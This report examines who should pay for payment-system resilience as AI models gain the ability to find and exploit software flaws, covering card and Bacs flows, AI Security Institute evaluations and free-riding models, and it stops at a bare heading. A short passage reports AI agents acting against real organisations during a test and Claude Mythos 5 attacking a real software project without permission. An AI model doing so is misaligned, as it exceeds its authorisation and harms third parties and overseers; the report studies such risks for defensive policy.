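# Who is responsible for resilience when AI misuse threatens shared payment systems?

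## What do payments depend on, and what would a system-wide failure be?

A payment system is the set of shared rules and technology used to move money between customers of different banks. Every modern economy relies on a small number of these systems. Card networks handle purchases in shops and online, retail payment systems handle wages, pensions and household bills, and high-value systems handle large payments among banks and companies. Competing banks connect to the same payment systems and often use the same cloud providers and software. A fault in any of these shared systems or services can stop payments at many banks at once.

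Regulators and economists have traditionally worried more about banks running out of money than about payment systems failing. The risk of a system failure has grown as people have given up cash and as AI models have become able to find and exploit software flaws. Nobody has settled who should prepare for such a failure or who should pay for the preparation. Any answer depends on what a payment passes through.

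### A card purchase

When a customer in Britain pays £40 for groceries with a debit card, three parties take part besides the customer and the shop. The issuer is the bank that gave the customer the card. The acquirer is the bank or processing company that accepts card payments for the shop. The card network, nearly always Visa or Mastercard, connects the two. People in the UK used cards for 61% of all payments in 2023, and Visa and Mastercard carry over 95% of transactions on UK-issued cards, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2025).

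The Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review into the supply of card-acquiring services* (2021) sets out the steps of a card purchase in an annex. The shop's terminal reads the card and sends the details to the acquirer, which forwards a request through the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account holds enough money and that nobody has reported the card lost or stolen, then sends its approval or refusal back along the same path. This process is called authorisation. Online purchases work the same way, except that software called a payment gateway replaces the terminal. Some terminals can also approve a purchase offline, without contacting the issuer, which allows sales to continue when the connection is down.

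When the customer leaves with the groceries, the issuer has earmarked £40 in the account, but no money has yet moved between the banks. Issuers and acquirers must first exchange transaction data to establish what each owes (clearing) and then pay those debts (settlement).

Because clearing comes first, the banks can settle only the net amounts they owe. Suppose customers of Bank A spend £10 million in shops that Bank B serves, and customers of Bank B spend £9 million in shops that Bank A serves. Bank A pays Bank B £1 million, which settles both debts. With dozens of banks, each still ends the cycle with one amount to pay or receive. The network sends these amounts to the central bank, which moves the money between the banks' accounts there. The shop gets its money from the acquirer one or more days after the sale.

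In Britain those accounts sit in the Bank of England's real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system. Banks use it to settle their largest payments one by one, in full, in central bank money. These payments go through CHAPS, which settled an average of £344 billion each working day in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. The card networks use the same accounts but settle only the net amounts, so the sums are much smaller, about £2.2 billion a day for Visa Europe and £1.4 billion for Mastercard.

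Authorisation and settlement can fail separately. When authorisation fails, customers cannot pay at the till. The public might not notice a settlement failure for a day or two, because customers have already taken their goods and the unpaid claims are between banks.

### A salary

Bacs is a retail payment system owned by the company Pay.UK. According to Pay.UK's *Bacs System Principles* (2026), more than 150,000 organisations use Bacs to pay people, and nearly 90% of Britain's workforce receives its wages through it. Bacs is much slower than a card network, taking three working days for each payment.

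To pay staff on Friday, an employer sends Bacs a file of payment instructions on Wednesday, directly or through a payroll bureau. Bacs sorts the instructions by bank code and sends each employee's bank its share. Each bank must wait for the whole day's output before processing it, because a later item can cancel an earlier one. The banks process the instructions on Thursday. On Friday they credit the employees and debit the employer, and at 09:30 they settle the net amounts in the RTGS system. These amounts averaged about £5.3 billion a day in 2024.

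If one participating bank lacks the funds at 09:30, settlement fails for all of them. To prevent this, each bank must keep cash at the Bank of England as security, at least equal to the cap on what it may owe. This cash covers a bank that cannot pay, but it does not help if Bacs itself cannot calculate what each bank owes.

The slow cycle gives Bacs some time to recover from a fault. A two-hour fault on Thursday may have no remaining effect by Friday, whereas a two-hour fault at a card network on a Saturday afternoon leaves shoppers unable to pay for those two hours. A Bacs fault at the end of the month that lasted longer than the cycle could absorb would be more serious.

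### What the two payments share

The shopper's and the employee's payments have little in common at the top of the chain, but lower down they depend on more and more of the same things.

| Layer | Card purchase | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| Payer and payee | Shopper and shop | Employer and employee |
| Their banks | Issuer and acquirer | Employer's bank and employee's bank |
| Payment system | Visa or Mastercard | Bacs |
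| Clearing | In batches through the day | Across the first two working days |
| Settlement | Net, in the RTGS system | Net, in the RTGS system, at 09:30 on day three |
| Underneath | Telecoms, data centres, cloud services, common software, electricity | The same |

Seven retail payment systems settle in the Bank of England's RTGS system, including those for cheques and most instant bank transfers. They are not completely separate above the settlement level either. Vocalink, which tests the connections of banks joining Bacs, has belonged to Mastercard since 2017.

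The bottom row of the table is the hardest to assess. Banks reach Bacs over specialised data networks and prove their identity with digital certificates. Many also store data and run programs on computers rented from cloud providers. Pay.UK accepts cloud services as long as they do not harm resilience or add to systemic risk. A single bank can hardly judge whether its cloud service meets that condition, because the answer depends partly on how many other banks use the same provider.

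Cloud services also depend on the electricity supply. In June 2026 a power failure at Worldpay, which processes card payments for merchants, stopped cards working in pubs and shops during England's World Cup match against Ghana, and customers went to cash machines (Ingham, 2026, *Worldpay outage leaves pubs and shops scrambling for cash during England match*).

### When one failure becomes everybody's

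In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform, which broke down immediately. The failure affected every branch and a large share of TSB's 5.2 million customers, but other banks kept operating, so a TSB customer with an account elsewhere could still pay for things. A system-wide failure stops many firms at once. When the card network is down, a second bank account is not much use unless the shop takes something other than cards.

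The line between one bank's failure and a system-wide failure can blur. On 16 November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, caused delays for its own customers. Customers of several other large banks also reported trouble, as did users of Zelle, a service for sending money to friends and family. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays for major US banks* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes a Chase spokesman who said this was "not a systemic issue", because it affected other banks only in transactions with Chase. The company behind Zelle said its network was fully operational, which supports Chase's account. Still, the reports from other banks' customers show that a fault at one very large bank can affect people who bank elsewhere, and a stoppage of several days would have been harder to call "not systemic".

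Trouble can reach many firms by three routes, and the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2024) covers all of them.

Payment hubs sometimes fail. In June 2018, a partial fault at Visa Europe stopped 5.2 million transactions from processing correctly. In August 2026, a Mastercard update went wrong on a Saturday and left an undisclosed number of Australian cardholders unable to pay, according to TechSpot's *A botched Mastercard update left Australian shoppers unable to pay* (2026). British shops cannot easily route around a failing network, because no other company offers the core processing. Accepting both Visa and Mastercard gives shops only a partial fallback (a separate way to pay when the usual one is down), because shoppers tend to have a single preferred way to pay for any given kind of purchase, as the Payment Systems Regulator found. A hub can go down without much harm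 where real alternatives exist. When ransomware hit ICBC Financial Services, an important clearing firm for US government bonds, in November 2023, the wider effect was small because traders had several other ways to trade.

Firms that never deal with each other may fail together because they rely on the same supplier or software. In 2020 attackers exploited this kind of dependence through a weakness in software from SolarWinds, which many organisations used to manage their networks. In January 2023 a ransomware attack on ION, which supplies clearing services for derivatives, disrupted the processing of its clients' trades. The Bank of England also points out that firms may all plan to fall back on the same emergency resources, which may not have enough capacity for everyone. Shared suppliers and software are the route to system-wide failure where AI matters most, because a flaw in common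 software affects every firm that runs it.

Problems can also spread from firm to firm, because banks use incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. The Bank of England cites research by Kotidis and Schreft on a cyberattack that hit an American technology supplier and kept several banks from sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's high-value payment system. Banks that the attack had not touched received less than usual and had to draw on reserves or borrow. Customers who see an outage at one bank may also withdraw their money from a similar bank that is working normally. The Bank of England considers this loss of confidence the most likely way for a technical failure to cause financial instability, though in March 2024 it knew of no UK case where that had happened.

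The law professor Hilary Allen thinks the worst system-wide failure would look more like a rolling blackout than a bank run. When part of a power grid fails, its load shifts to the remaining parts and makes them more likely to fail. Allen (2021), in *Payments Failure*, argues that careful risk management at each payment provider can even make the whole system more fragile, if the steps one provider takes to protect itself disrupt others. For example, a bank that suspects an attack may be sensible to cut its link to a payment system, but this also stops payments to other banks. Allen offers this as conjecture, and the record so far gives it limited support. A software fault at the Bank of New York in 1985 and the attacks of September 11, 2001 both disrupted payments between banks, but retail payments kept running.

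### Some terms

Operational resilience is the ability to keep vital services going through a disruption or restore them quickly. The concept is based on the assumption that some disruptions are unavoidable. Regulators set an impact tolerance, which is the longest or worst disruption they judge bearable. The UK's tolerance for critical payments is that the financial system should be able to complete them by the end of the day they are due.

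An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who did not make it. If a bank skimps on maintenance and the resulting outage stops a builder from paying a supplier who banks elsewhere, the supplier's loss is an externality.

A public good is something that one person can use without reducing its benefit to others, and that nobody can easily be excluded from. Street lighting is the usual example. General confidence that payments will go through tomorrow comes close to being a public good, though access to a payment system is not one, because operators can turn a bank away.

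Free-riding, which need not be dishonest, means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. For example, a bank that spends nothing on a common fallback still gains from the calm that the fallback brings.

A dual-use capability is one that helps both defenders and attackers. For example, finding a flaw in software lets the maintainer repair the program, but it also lets a thief break into it.

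### The puzzle, and who might answer for it

Suppose a bank's board can fund only one project. It can either protect the bank against a failure of its own systems or build a fallback in case the card network or a widely used cloud provider goes down. If only the bank fails, it can lose customers to rivals and gets bad press, whereas in a wider failure its rivals are down too and most of the blame falls elsewhere. The fallback would also be of little use unless other banks and shops could work with it. So the board protects the bank's own systems, which is hard to call unreasonable. But every other board can reason the same way, so each firm has the least reason to prepare for the failure that would hurt society most.

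In a 2024 speech a Bank of England supervisor imagined the day itself. The phone rings at 7am, a payment operator's systems are down, the cause is unknown, and customers around the country cannot pay for their coffee. The supervisor's first demands go to the operator's chief executive: say what has broken, and have a plan ready. The same speech acknowledged that no single firm can manage the risk that certain shared suppliers pose to the whole system, while insisting that payment systems and other financial market infrastructures (the clearing houses and securities depositories on which many firms depend) remain responsible for their own resilience. Both statements can be true, and between them they leave a good deal of risk without an obvious owner. Six kinds of actor could make that morning less likely, or shorter:

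- Firms, meaning banks and merchants, which choose their own systems, suppliers and fallbacks.
- Infrastructure operators such as Visa, Mastercard and Pay.UK, which run the hubs and set the conditions for joining them.
- Suppliers of cloud services, telecoms and software, which can often repair a fault for all their customers at once.
- Central banks, which usually run the RTGS system and often supervise the other operators too.
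- Governments, which write the law and can spend public money when losses outrun what firms can bear.
- AI developers, which decide what dual-use capabilities to build and whom to let use them.

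## How has AI changed the risk of a shared failure?

How much each of these six should do depends partly on the likelihood of a shared failure, which has become harder to judge since the spring of 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws, work out how to exploit them and carry out a multi-step attack on its own. Anthropic released it only to selected partners. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well a few weeks later.

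### What the models can do

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models for these abilities since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model has to find a flaw planted in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden token. AISI has 95 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, and before April 2025 no model could complete any at the expert level. A year later, Mythos Preview completed expert tasks 68.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 71.4%, according to *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The gap between the two models means little, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports 73% for Mythos Preview.

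Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack takes dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a simulated company network, called The Last Ones, in which a model starts with some access and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing 6 attempts in 10 and had completed a second simulated network that no model had solved before.

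The test networks are easier to attack than a bank because they have no defenders, they lack the usual security tools, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would be able to break into a well-defended system. But in one way the tests understate what the models can do, because AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and the best models were still improving when they reached the cap.

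AISI also estimates how fast the models are improving by tracking the longest tasks they can complete four times out of five, with length measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI cannot tell by how much, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and the two models complete nearly all of them.

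Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), one of their reasons was that GPT-5.5 equalled it on a range of benchmarks. This is a good reason not to treat Mythos as unique, but it also means that banks have two such models to worry about.

Later models have gone further. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. Astra solved 86 of them, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates by predicted difficulty:

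| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra also found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database program, which Irregular is reporting to the makers. But it had no success against fully hardened targets and was no better than Sol at evading detection. In August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. By early September, it had released Astra as its first model past that threshold (Patience, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

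Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In July AISI found that the leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do repeat it, limiting who may use the strongest models will delay attackers by months rather than years.

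### What an attack costs

AI companies charge by the token, which makes it possible to estimate roughly what an attack would cost. Aldasoro and colleagues think a full attack takes about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 prices, those tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other frontier models such as GPT-5.5, and as little as $50 to $100 with cheaper models.

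These prices are per attempt. Mythos Preview first finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so if each attempt costs $5,000 to $10,000, a completed takeover costs about $17,000 to $33,000 on average. The newer version finished 6 times in 10, which lowers the average to between about $8,000 and $17,000. A $50 attempt gains an attacker nothing if the model never reaches the end. Even the highest of these sums is small next to what a criminal group might hope to steal from a bank, and a hostile government could easily afford it.

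People are also finding more flaws to exploit. Researchers list software flaws in a public catalogue that scores their severity out of 10, with 9 or more counting as critical. BIS economists counted about 7 critical flaws added a day in 2018–21, 10 a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026.

The last figure covers only seven weeks. Aldasoro and colleagues think Mythos and similar models may explain the jump, but they warn that the count also grows with the software industry and the number of people looking for flaws. Some of the increase may be good news, because software makers can fix a flaw once someone reports it. The repair work has grown, however. The October 2026 "Patch Tuesday", the monthly release date for software fixes, listed a record of more than 1,400 flaws, according to *CISA warns of new Ivanti bug being exploited* (Greig, 2026).

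### Why shared systems are more exposed

Suppose ten banks run ten different programs, and each bank has a 1% chance of a crippling attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all ten banks suffer one in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. Now suppose all ten run the same program, and one attack on it would stop them all. The chance of losing all ten is then 1%. Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a board that looks only at its own bank would see no difference. If AI doubles the risk of an attack, the board sees its own bank's risk rise from 1% to 2%, but not that shared software has made the risk of a system-wide failure rise by the same amount.

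Real banks fall somewhere between these extremes. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, examined their common exposures in July. According to its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), financial firms often use the same or very similar technology, so a flaw in a popular program or free code library could lead to a cluster of successful attacks. The cluster would be larger if the supplier had a larger market share. The ESRB worries most about payment systems and other financial market infrastructures, because their users have few alternatives.

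AI also leaves less time to repair a flaw. A researcher who finds one usually tells the maker privately and often waits as long as 90 days before publishing. Even after publication, attackers used to need time to build a working attack, which gave firms time to install the repair. Attackers can now use a model to analyze the repair and find the flaw it fixes. The ESRB estimates that the time defenders can count on has shrunk from weeks to hours. In some critical systems, a bank may be unable to test and install a repair before an attack is ready.

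In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of the exploitation tracked by the security company Rapid7 began within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). This fits the ESRB's account, but it does not show that AI caused the speed. Some attackers exploit flaws before they are disclosed. Greig reported that in October 2026 investigators found that intruders had used flaws unknown to the maker to break into a remote-access device with every available patch installed.

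Banks cannot install every repair at once, because a repair can break the system it is meant to protect. A bank remains exposed while it tests a repair, but if it skips the tests, it risks causing an outage. Banks normally repair the most dangerous flaws first, but this helps little when dozens are critical. The ESRB expects more accidental outages as a result. It cites the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed computers around the world and cost the 500 largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more. A faulty repair can also cause a shared failure when many banks install it on the same night.

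### Three scenarios

The ESRB describes three ways the risk could develop, in order of severity. It does not assign probabilities to them.

In the mildest scenario, criminal groups get hold of capable AI models and attack the easiest targets, which are small banks, non-bank lenders and cryptocurrency firms. The attacks are separate and local. Several cryptocurrency firms go bankrupt and one bank fails. Payments keep working, but customers of small banks get nervous and move their deposits to large ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, and more money leaves.

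In the middle scenario, a few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence services have infiltrated most large EU banks and financial authorities. Nothing breaks, and bank staff dismiss the oddities they notice as system noise. European banks slowly lose business to foreign rivals that know their plans.

Only the most severe scenario is a system-wide failure in the sense used here. In that scenario, a hostile state obtains a frontier model and uses it to gain footholds in payment, clearing and settlement systems. It fears that others will soon have the model too, so it attacks early and all at once, while spreading false information to frighten the public. It also leaks the model, and criminals and activists join in. The operators' fallback arrangements cannot cope with so many simultaneous failures.

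These scenarios are meant for planning and are not forecasts. All three assume that the defenders lack good access to the models the attackers use. The ESRB had reason to assume this, since Anthropic had just suspended all customers' access to its latest models, citing American export controls. Banks with the same models as their attackers would be better able to find the intruders in the second and third scenarios before they did damage.

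### The case for defenders

Aldasoro and colleagues explain that AI suits attackers well because an attack is a sequence of steps, and it is immediately clear whether each step worked. Defenders get the same quick feedback when they search their own systems.

Some defenders are already using AI to find and fix weaknesses. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview, an AI model. By May, banks in the United States, the EU and Japan were repairing weaknesses that Mythos had found, and large banks were sharing their findings with smaller ones, according to the World Economic Forum's *Banks race to patch cyber vulnerabilities and other cybersecurity news* (2026).

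The ESRB expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier technological changes did, but to give attackers a "decisive" advantage in the short and medium term. Attackers need only one way in, whereas defenders have to protect everything all the time. Banks also have to keep their services running, follow rules on testing, and wait for fixes from suppliers and the volunteers who maintain free software. Some of the banks' oldest systems date from a time when designers gave little thought to security.

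Much depends on whether the supply of undiscovered flaws shrinks. If Mythos and its successors find most of the old flaws in a database program, for example, and its maker fixes them, the next attacker has fewer to exploit. But if new code adds flaws as fast as people remove old ones, or if each new model finds flaws the last one missed, attackers and defenders will keep racing to find them. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the pace of fixes will stay high or fall back. The ESRB bases its long-run optimism on historical precedent and gives no date for the improvement.

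Sharing software can help defenders, because one repair from its maker can protect all ten banks that run the same program, whereas ten separate programs would need ten repairs. A cloud provider can also install the repair for its customers. But most shared software depends on each user to install the repair, and users who are slow to do so remain exposed.

### What has happened so far

The 2026 outages at Worldpay, Mastercard and JPMorgan Chase all began with faults and not with attacks.

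AI played a part in that autumn's widest disruption, but defenders were the ones using it. PHP is a programming language that runs up to 70% of the world's websites. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reports that researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in it, and Scribner's *Black October* (2026) reports that the AI was OpenAI's. The flaws could let a stranger take over a web server. The PHP team released emergency fixes on 21 October, and governments and companies around the world took websites offline the same day. Morina's *Central banks monitoring global cyber security threat* (2026) reported on 22 October that security agencies were urging organisations to update immediately or disconnect their systems.

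*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anybody had hacked the sites. Attackers later exploited both flaws. On 26 October the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added them to its list of flaws known to be exploited and gave federal agencies three days to install the repairs, according to *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* (Kelly, 2026). The listing does not show whether the attackers used AI.

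According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI maintains that AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, this is a success for defenders, because the flaws had been in the code for years and a criminal who found them would have told nobody. But the discovery also set off the outages. Thousands of organisations that shared only a programming language had to choose on the same day between closing their sites and leaving them exposed. A flaw in payment software that many banks use would force them all to make the same choice.

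The evidence that attackers use AI is stronger for break-ins than for outages. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that hackers were using AI agents against governments and critical infrastructure around the world. Earlier that week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" such incidents in the United States, but it gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Both agencies were describing software that automates the steps of an attack while people still choose the targets. In CISA's view, the tools make attacks faster and more numerous but do not change the methods.

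Microsoft attributed one campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group had compromised ConnectWise, a software supplier, and used that access to reach the supplier's customers. The group's AI agents tried to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and in several attacks they gained privileged access in under three hours. In another campaign, also from China, the attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine. AI therefore lets a small group attack many organisations, but most of the attacks fail. The ConnectWise case is more worrying for payments because the attackers could reach many firms through a single supplier.

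AISI disclosed that its AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine test. It later examined why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project without anyone's permission. The model had internet access for the test, and an ordinary user's model may have it too.

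## Why do firms supply too little resilience?

If AI has made a shared failure more likely, firms have more reason to spend on preventing one. Economists have long argued that firms will spend too little anyway, because a firm that pays for protection often gets only part of the benefit. International Monetary Fund staff repeated the point in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), which gives "limited private incentives" as one reason for governments to get involved. Theory alone can't show whether firms do spend too little, but it explains how they could even when every firm behaves sensibly, and why a remedy that works in one case can fail in another.

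### Who gets the benefit

A second data centre lets a bank keep working when its main one floods. The bank keeps its customers and income, and its competitors gain almost nothing from the second centre. This kind of resilience is a private good, so a bank has good reason to buy a sensible amount of it.

A club good is one that members share and outsiders cannot use, like a private swimming pool. FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms warn each other about attacks, works roughly this way because it can limit its warnings to members. The operator of a payment system can also use the power to exclude. Bacs requires every member bank to put up cash as security, so none can leave that cost to the others. A club can therefore stop its members from free-riding, but it has less reason to consider outsiders, such as a shop that loses a day's sales.

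Repairs to free software are a public good. If one bank hires researchers who find a flaw in a free code library, the library's maintainers repair it for everybody, and the bank cannot charge its competitors for the benefit.

Much of what banks spend on resilience also benefits others. A bank that guards its connection to a payment system protects its own business, the other members and the people waiting for their wages. It pays the whole cost but mostly counts the benefit to itself. Loretta Mester, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, described the result in 2019, in a remark that opens *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2022): "if every firm thinks this way, there will be underinvestment in security".

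Even back-ups, which look private, can encourage free-riding. In *Data Redundancies and Cyber Attacks*, Garratt and Schilling (2024) model banks whose data exist in several full or partial copies. The extra copies lead the banks to free-ride, which leaves the data less secure than society would want. A financial market infrastructure that sees all the data can reduce this problem through its own security, but it cannot get the banks to do their full share. Garratt and Schilling conclude that this requires regulation.

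Firms can also underinvest in security that would benefit their own clients, because the clients cannot see it. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) models firms that handle clients' money. Clients cannot check how much a firm spends on security, so a safer firm cannot charge them more. Firms therefore have reason to protect themselves but not their clients, and the attacker targets the clients. Independent security ratings help a little. A regulator can do better by setting a minimum level of spending or making firms bear their clients' losses. In the model, either rule raises spending to the level firms would choose if clients could see it.

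Ahnert and colleagues left contagion between firms out of their model, so it misses some of the harm. They note that after a ransomware attack hit ICBC in 2023, it at one point owed the American bank BNY Mellon more than $9 billion.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways that people's contributions can combine to determine the level of a shared benefit. Suppose three banks make efforts of 2, 3 and 7. The benefit is 12 if it depends on total effort, 2 if it depends only on the weakest link, and 7 if it depends only on the best shot.

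Hal Varian, another economist, later applied the three cases to the reliability of computer systems. *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) credits him with the theoretical foundation for treating better cybersecurity as something that also benefits others.

Cash machines are an example of total effort. When Worldpay lost power in June and pub customers went to get cash, they depended on the number of working machines across all the banks. Varian showed that in this case the party with the most to gain relative to its costs may make all the effort. It stops when doing more is no longer worthwhile for it, and by then nobody else finds it worthwhile to contribute. The total is too low because the sole contributor ignores the benefits to everyone else.

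Settlement in Bacs is a weakest-link case, because one bank that cannot pay stops it for everybody, however much money the others have.

Attackers look for weak links too. In 2016 thieves hacked Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to the international bank messaging network to send false payment orders. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the money, paid some of them. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the theft a wake-up call because it showed that attacks on finance could threaten the whole financial system.

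In a pure weakest-link case, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful member, so all members settle at the level of care that suits whoever has the least to gain from security. Adding members makes security worse, because any newcomer may be more careless than the rest, whereas in a total-effort case a newcomer can only help.

Success in finding a flaw in software that many banks use depends on the best team searching for it. Once that team has found the flaw and the maker has fixed it, weaker teams searching the same code add nothing. Each bank would like someone else to pay for the best team, so perhaps nobody does.

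The same program can raise both problems within a week. In October, one group of researchers found the two PHP flaws for everyone, which was a best-shot problem. Every organisation then had to install the repair itself, which is a weakest-link problem where an intruder can get from one slow user to the others. A government that wants more flaws found should support the most capable teams, but if it wants firms to install repairs, it has to press the slowest ones.

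### Two banks and one breach

A careless partner can also make a firm's own care less useful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes this problem for airlines deciding whether to screen baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that had come from Malta and Frankfurt on other flights before its transfer in London. Pan Am would not have found it by screening only the bags its own passengers checked in.

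The model applies equally well to two banks, A and B, that exchange files every day. Each can pay c to protect itself, and a breach costs L. An unprotected bank has a chance p of a direct breach. Protection removes all of that risk but does not stop an intruder who arrives through the partner. If its partner is unprotected, a bank has a chance q of a breach through that partner. This chance can be larger than p because an intruder may pass through one bank without harming it to reach the other. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that a bank can lose L only once.

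Suppose L is 100, p is 0.2 and q is 0.5. Bank A then expects to pay:

| Who protects | Formula | If c = 5 | If c = 15 | If c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks | c | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| Only A | c + qL | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| Only B | pL | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | pL + (1 − p)qL | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The 60 in the bottom row is the sum of two expected costs. A has a 20% chance of a direct breach, which costs it 20 on average. In the other 80% of cases, A has a 50% chance of a breach spreading from B, which adds 0.8 × 50 = 40.

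If B protects itself, A can save pL by doing the same, so A protects when c is less than pL, which is 20. If B does not, A's expected cost is c + qL with protection and pL + (1 − p)qL without it, so A should protect only when c is less than pL(1 − q), which is 10. Protection is then worth half as much to A because half the time a breach would have come through B anyway.

At a cost of 5, each bank protects itself whatever the other does.

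If protection costs 15, A's best choice depends on B's. If B protects, A pays 15 with protection and 20 without it, so A protects too. If B does not, A pays 65 with protection and 60 without it, so A does not either. Both banks may therefore protect, or neither may. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither bank can gain by changing its choice alone.

When protection costs each bank 25, neither bank protects. If the other bank protects, a bank pays 25 by protecting and 20 by not protecting. If the other bank doesn't protect, a bank pays 75 by protecting and 60 by not protecting. Each bank therefore pays 60, although each would pay only 25 if both protected. Whenever protection costs each bank less than 60, their combined cost is lowest if both protect, but both are certain to protect only when it costs less than 10.

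The model is very simple. Real protection never removes a risk completely, and no bank knows its p or q. Banks also have different costs, and Kunreuther and Heal show that one bank may then protect itself while the other does not. But the basic problem does not depend on these details. Payment systems involve uncertainty, risks that depend on what others do, and non-additive losses. An appendix to a National Academies report, based on later work by the same two economists, identifies these three features as together enough to make underinvestment possible.

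More partners can make the problem much worse. Kunreuther and Heal found that in a computer network where an intruder can get from one machine to all the others, the incentive to protect one machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. If bank A had nine unprotected partners, each independently as dangerous as B, it would protect itself only if protection cost less than about 0.04, compared with 10 when B is the only partner.

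### When is a meeting enough?

A regulator might see two unprotected banks, each expecting to lose 60, whether the cost is 15 or 25, but the two cases need different remedies.

When protection costs 25, the problem is free-riding. If the regulator calls the banks together and both promise to protect themselves, each can still save 5 by breaking its promise. The agreement will last only if the regulator can impose a penalty of more than 5, or if somebody pays each bank more than 5 for as long as the protection is needed.

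If protection costs 15, a bank that breaks its promise to protect is 5 worse off when the other bank keeps its promise, so no penalty is necessary. The banks have a coordination problem, because each holds back only when it doubts that the other will protect. Let r be the probability that bank A assigns to bank B protecting. A expects to pay 15 + 50(1 − r) if it protects and 20r + 60(1 − r) if it does not, so protection is cheaper for A when r is more than one half. A convener whom both banks trust can therefore solve the problem by making each at least fairly confident that the other will protect, perhaps by sending independent testers to both.

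A temporary subsidy would also work. If B receives slightly more than 5, it will protect itself even while A does not. A will then protect itself too, and B will continue without the subsidy. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions under which a change by some firms tips the others in this way when the firms differ.

In an earlier version of their 2002 paper, Kunreuther and Heal doubted that insurance and liability would be enough to produce an efficient result. They looked to regulation, taxes and coordinating bodies such as industry associations. An industry association may be enough when the cost is 15, but at 25 it would need the power to fine its members. *Internalization of Externalities in Interdependent Security* (La, 2017) shows how a tax could work in a large network. If each firm pays for the risk it creates for others, under fairly mild conditions the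 firms' own choices lead to the best level of security for the whole network. The main difficulty is measuring that risk.

A regulator rarely knows which situation it faces. It can ask whether a firm would refuse to invest even if it were sure that all the others had invested. If the firm would still refuse, it needs a rule or money. If it would invest, a meeting may be enough, provided the firms believe what they hear there.

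Convening firms can help more when breaches spread easily. The two stable outcomes exist only when protection costs between pL(1 − q) and pL. That range is 10 to 20 when q is 0.5, but only 19.8 to 20 when q is 0.01, so almost any failure to protect in the second case is free-riding. Firms that share a payment system or cloud service are closer to the first case than two banks with little contact are.

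### Sharing a platform and fearing a run

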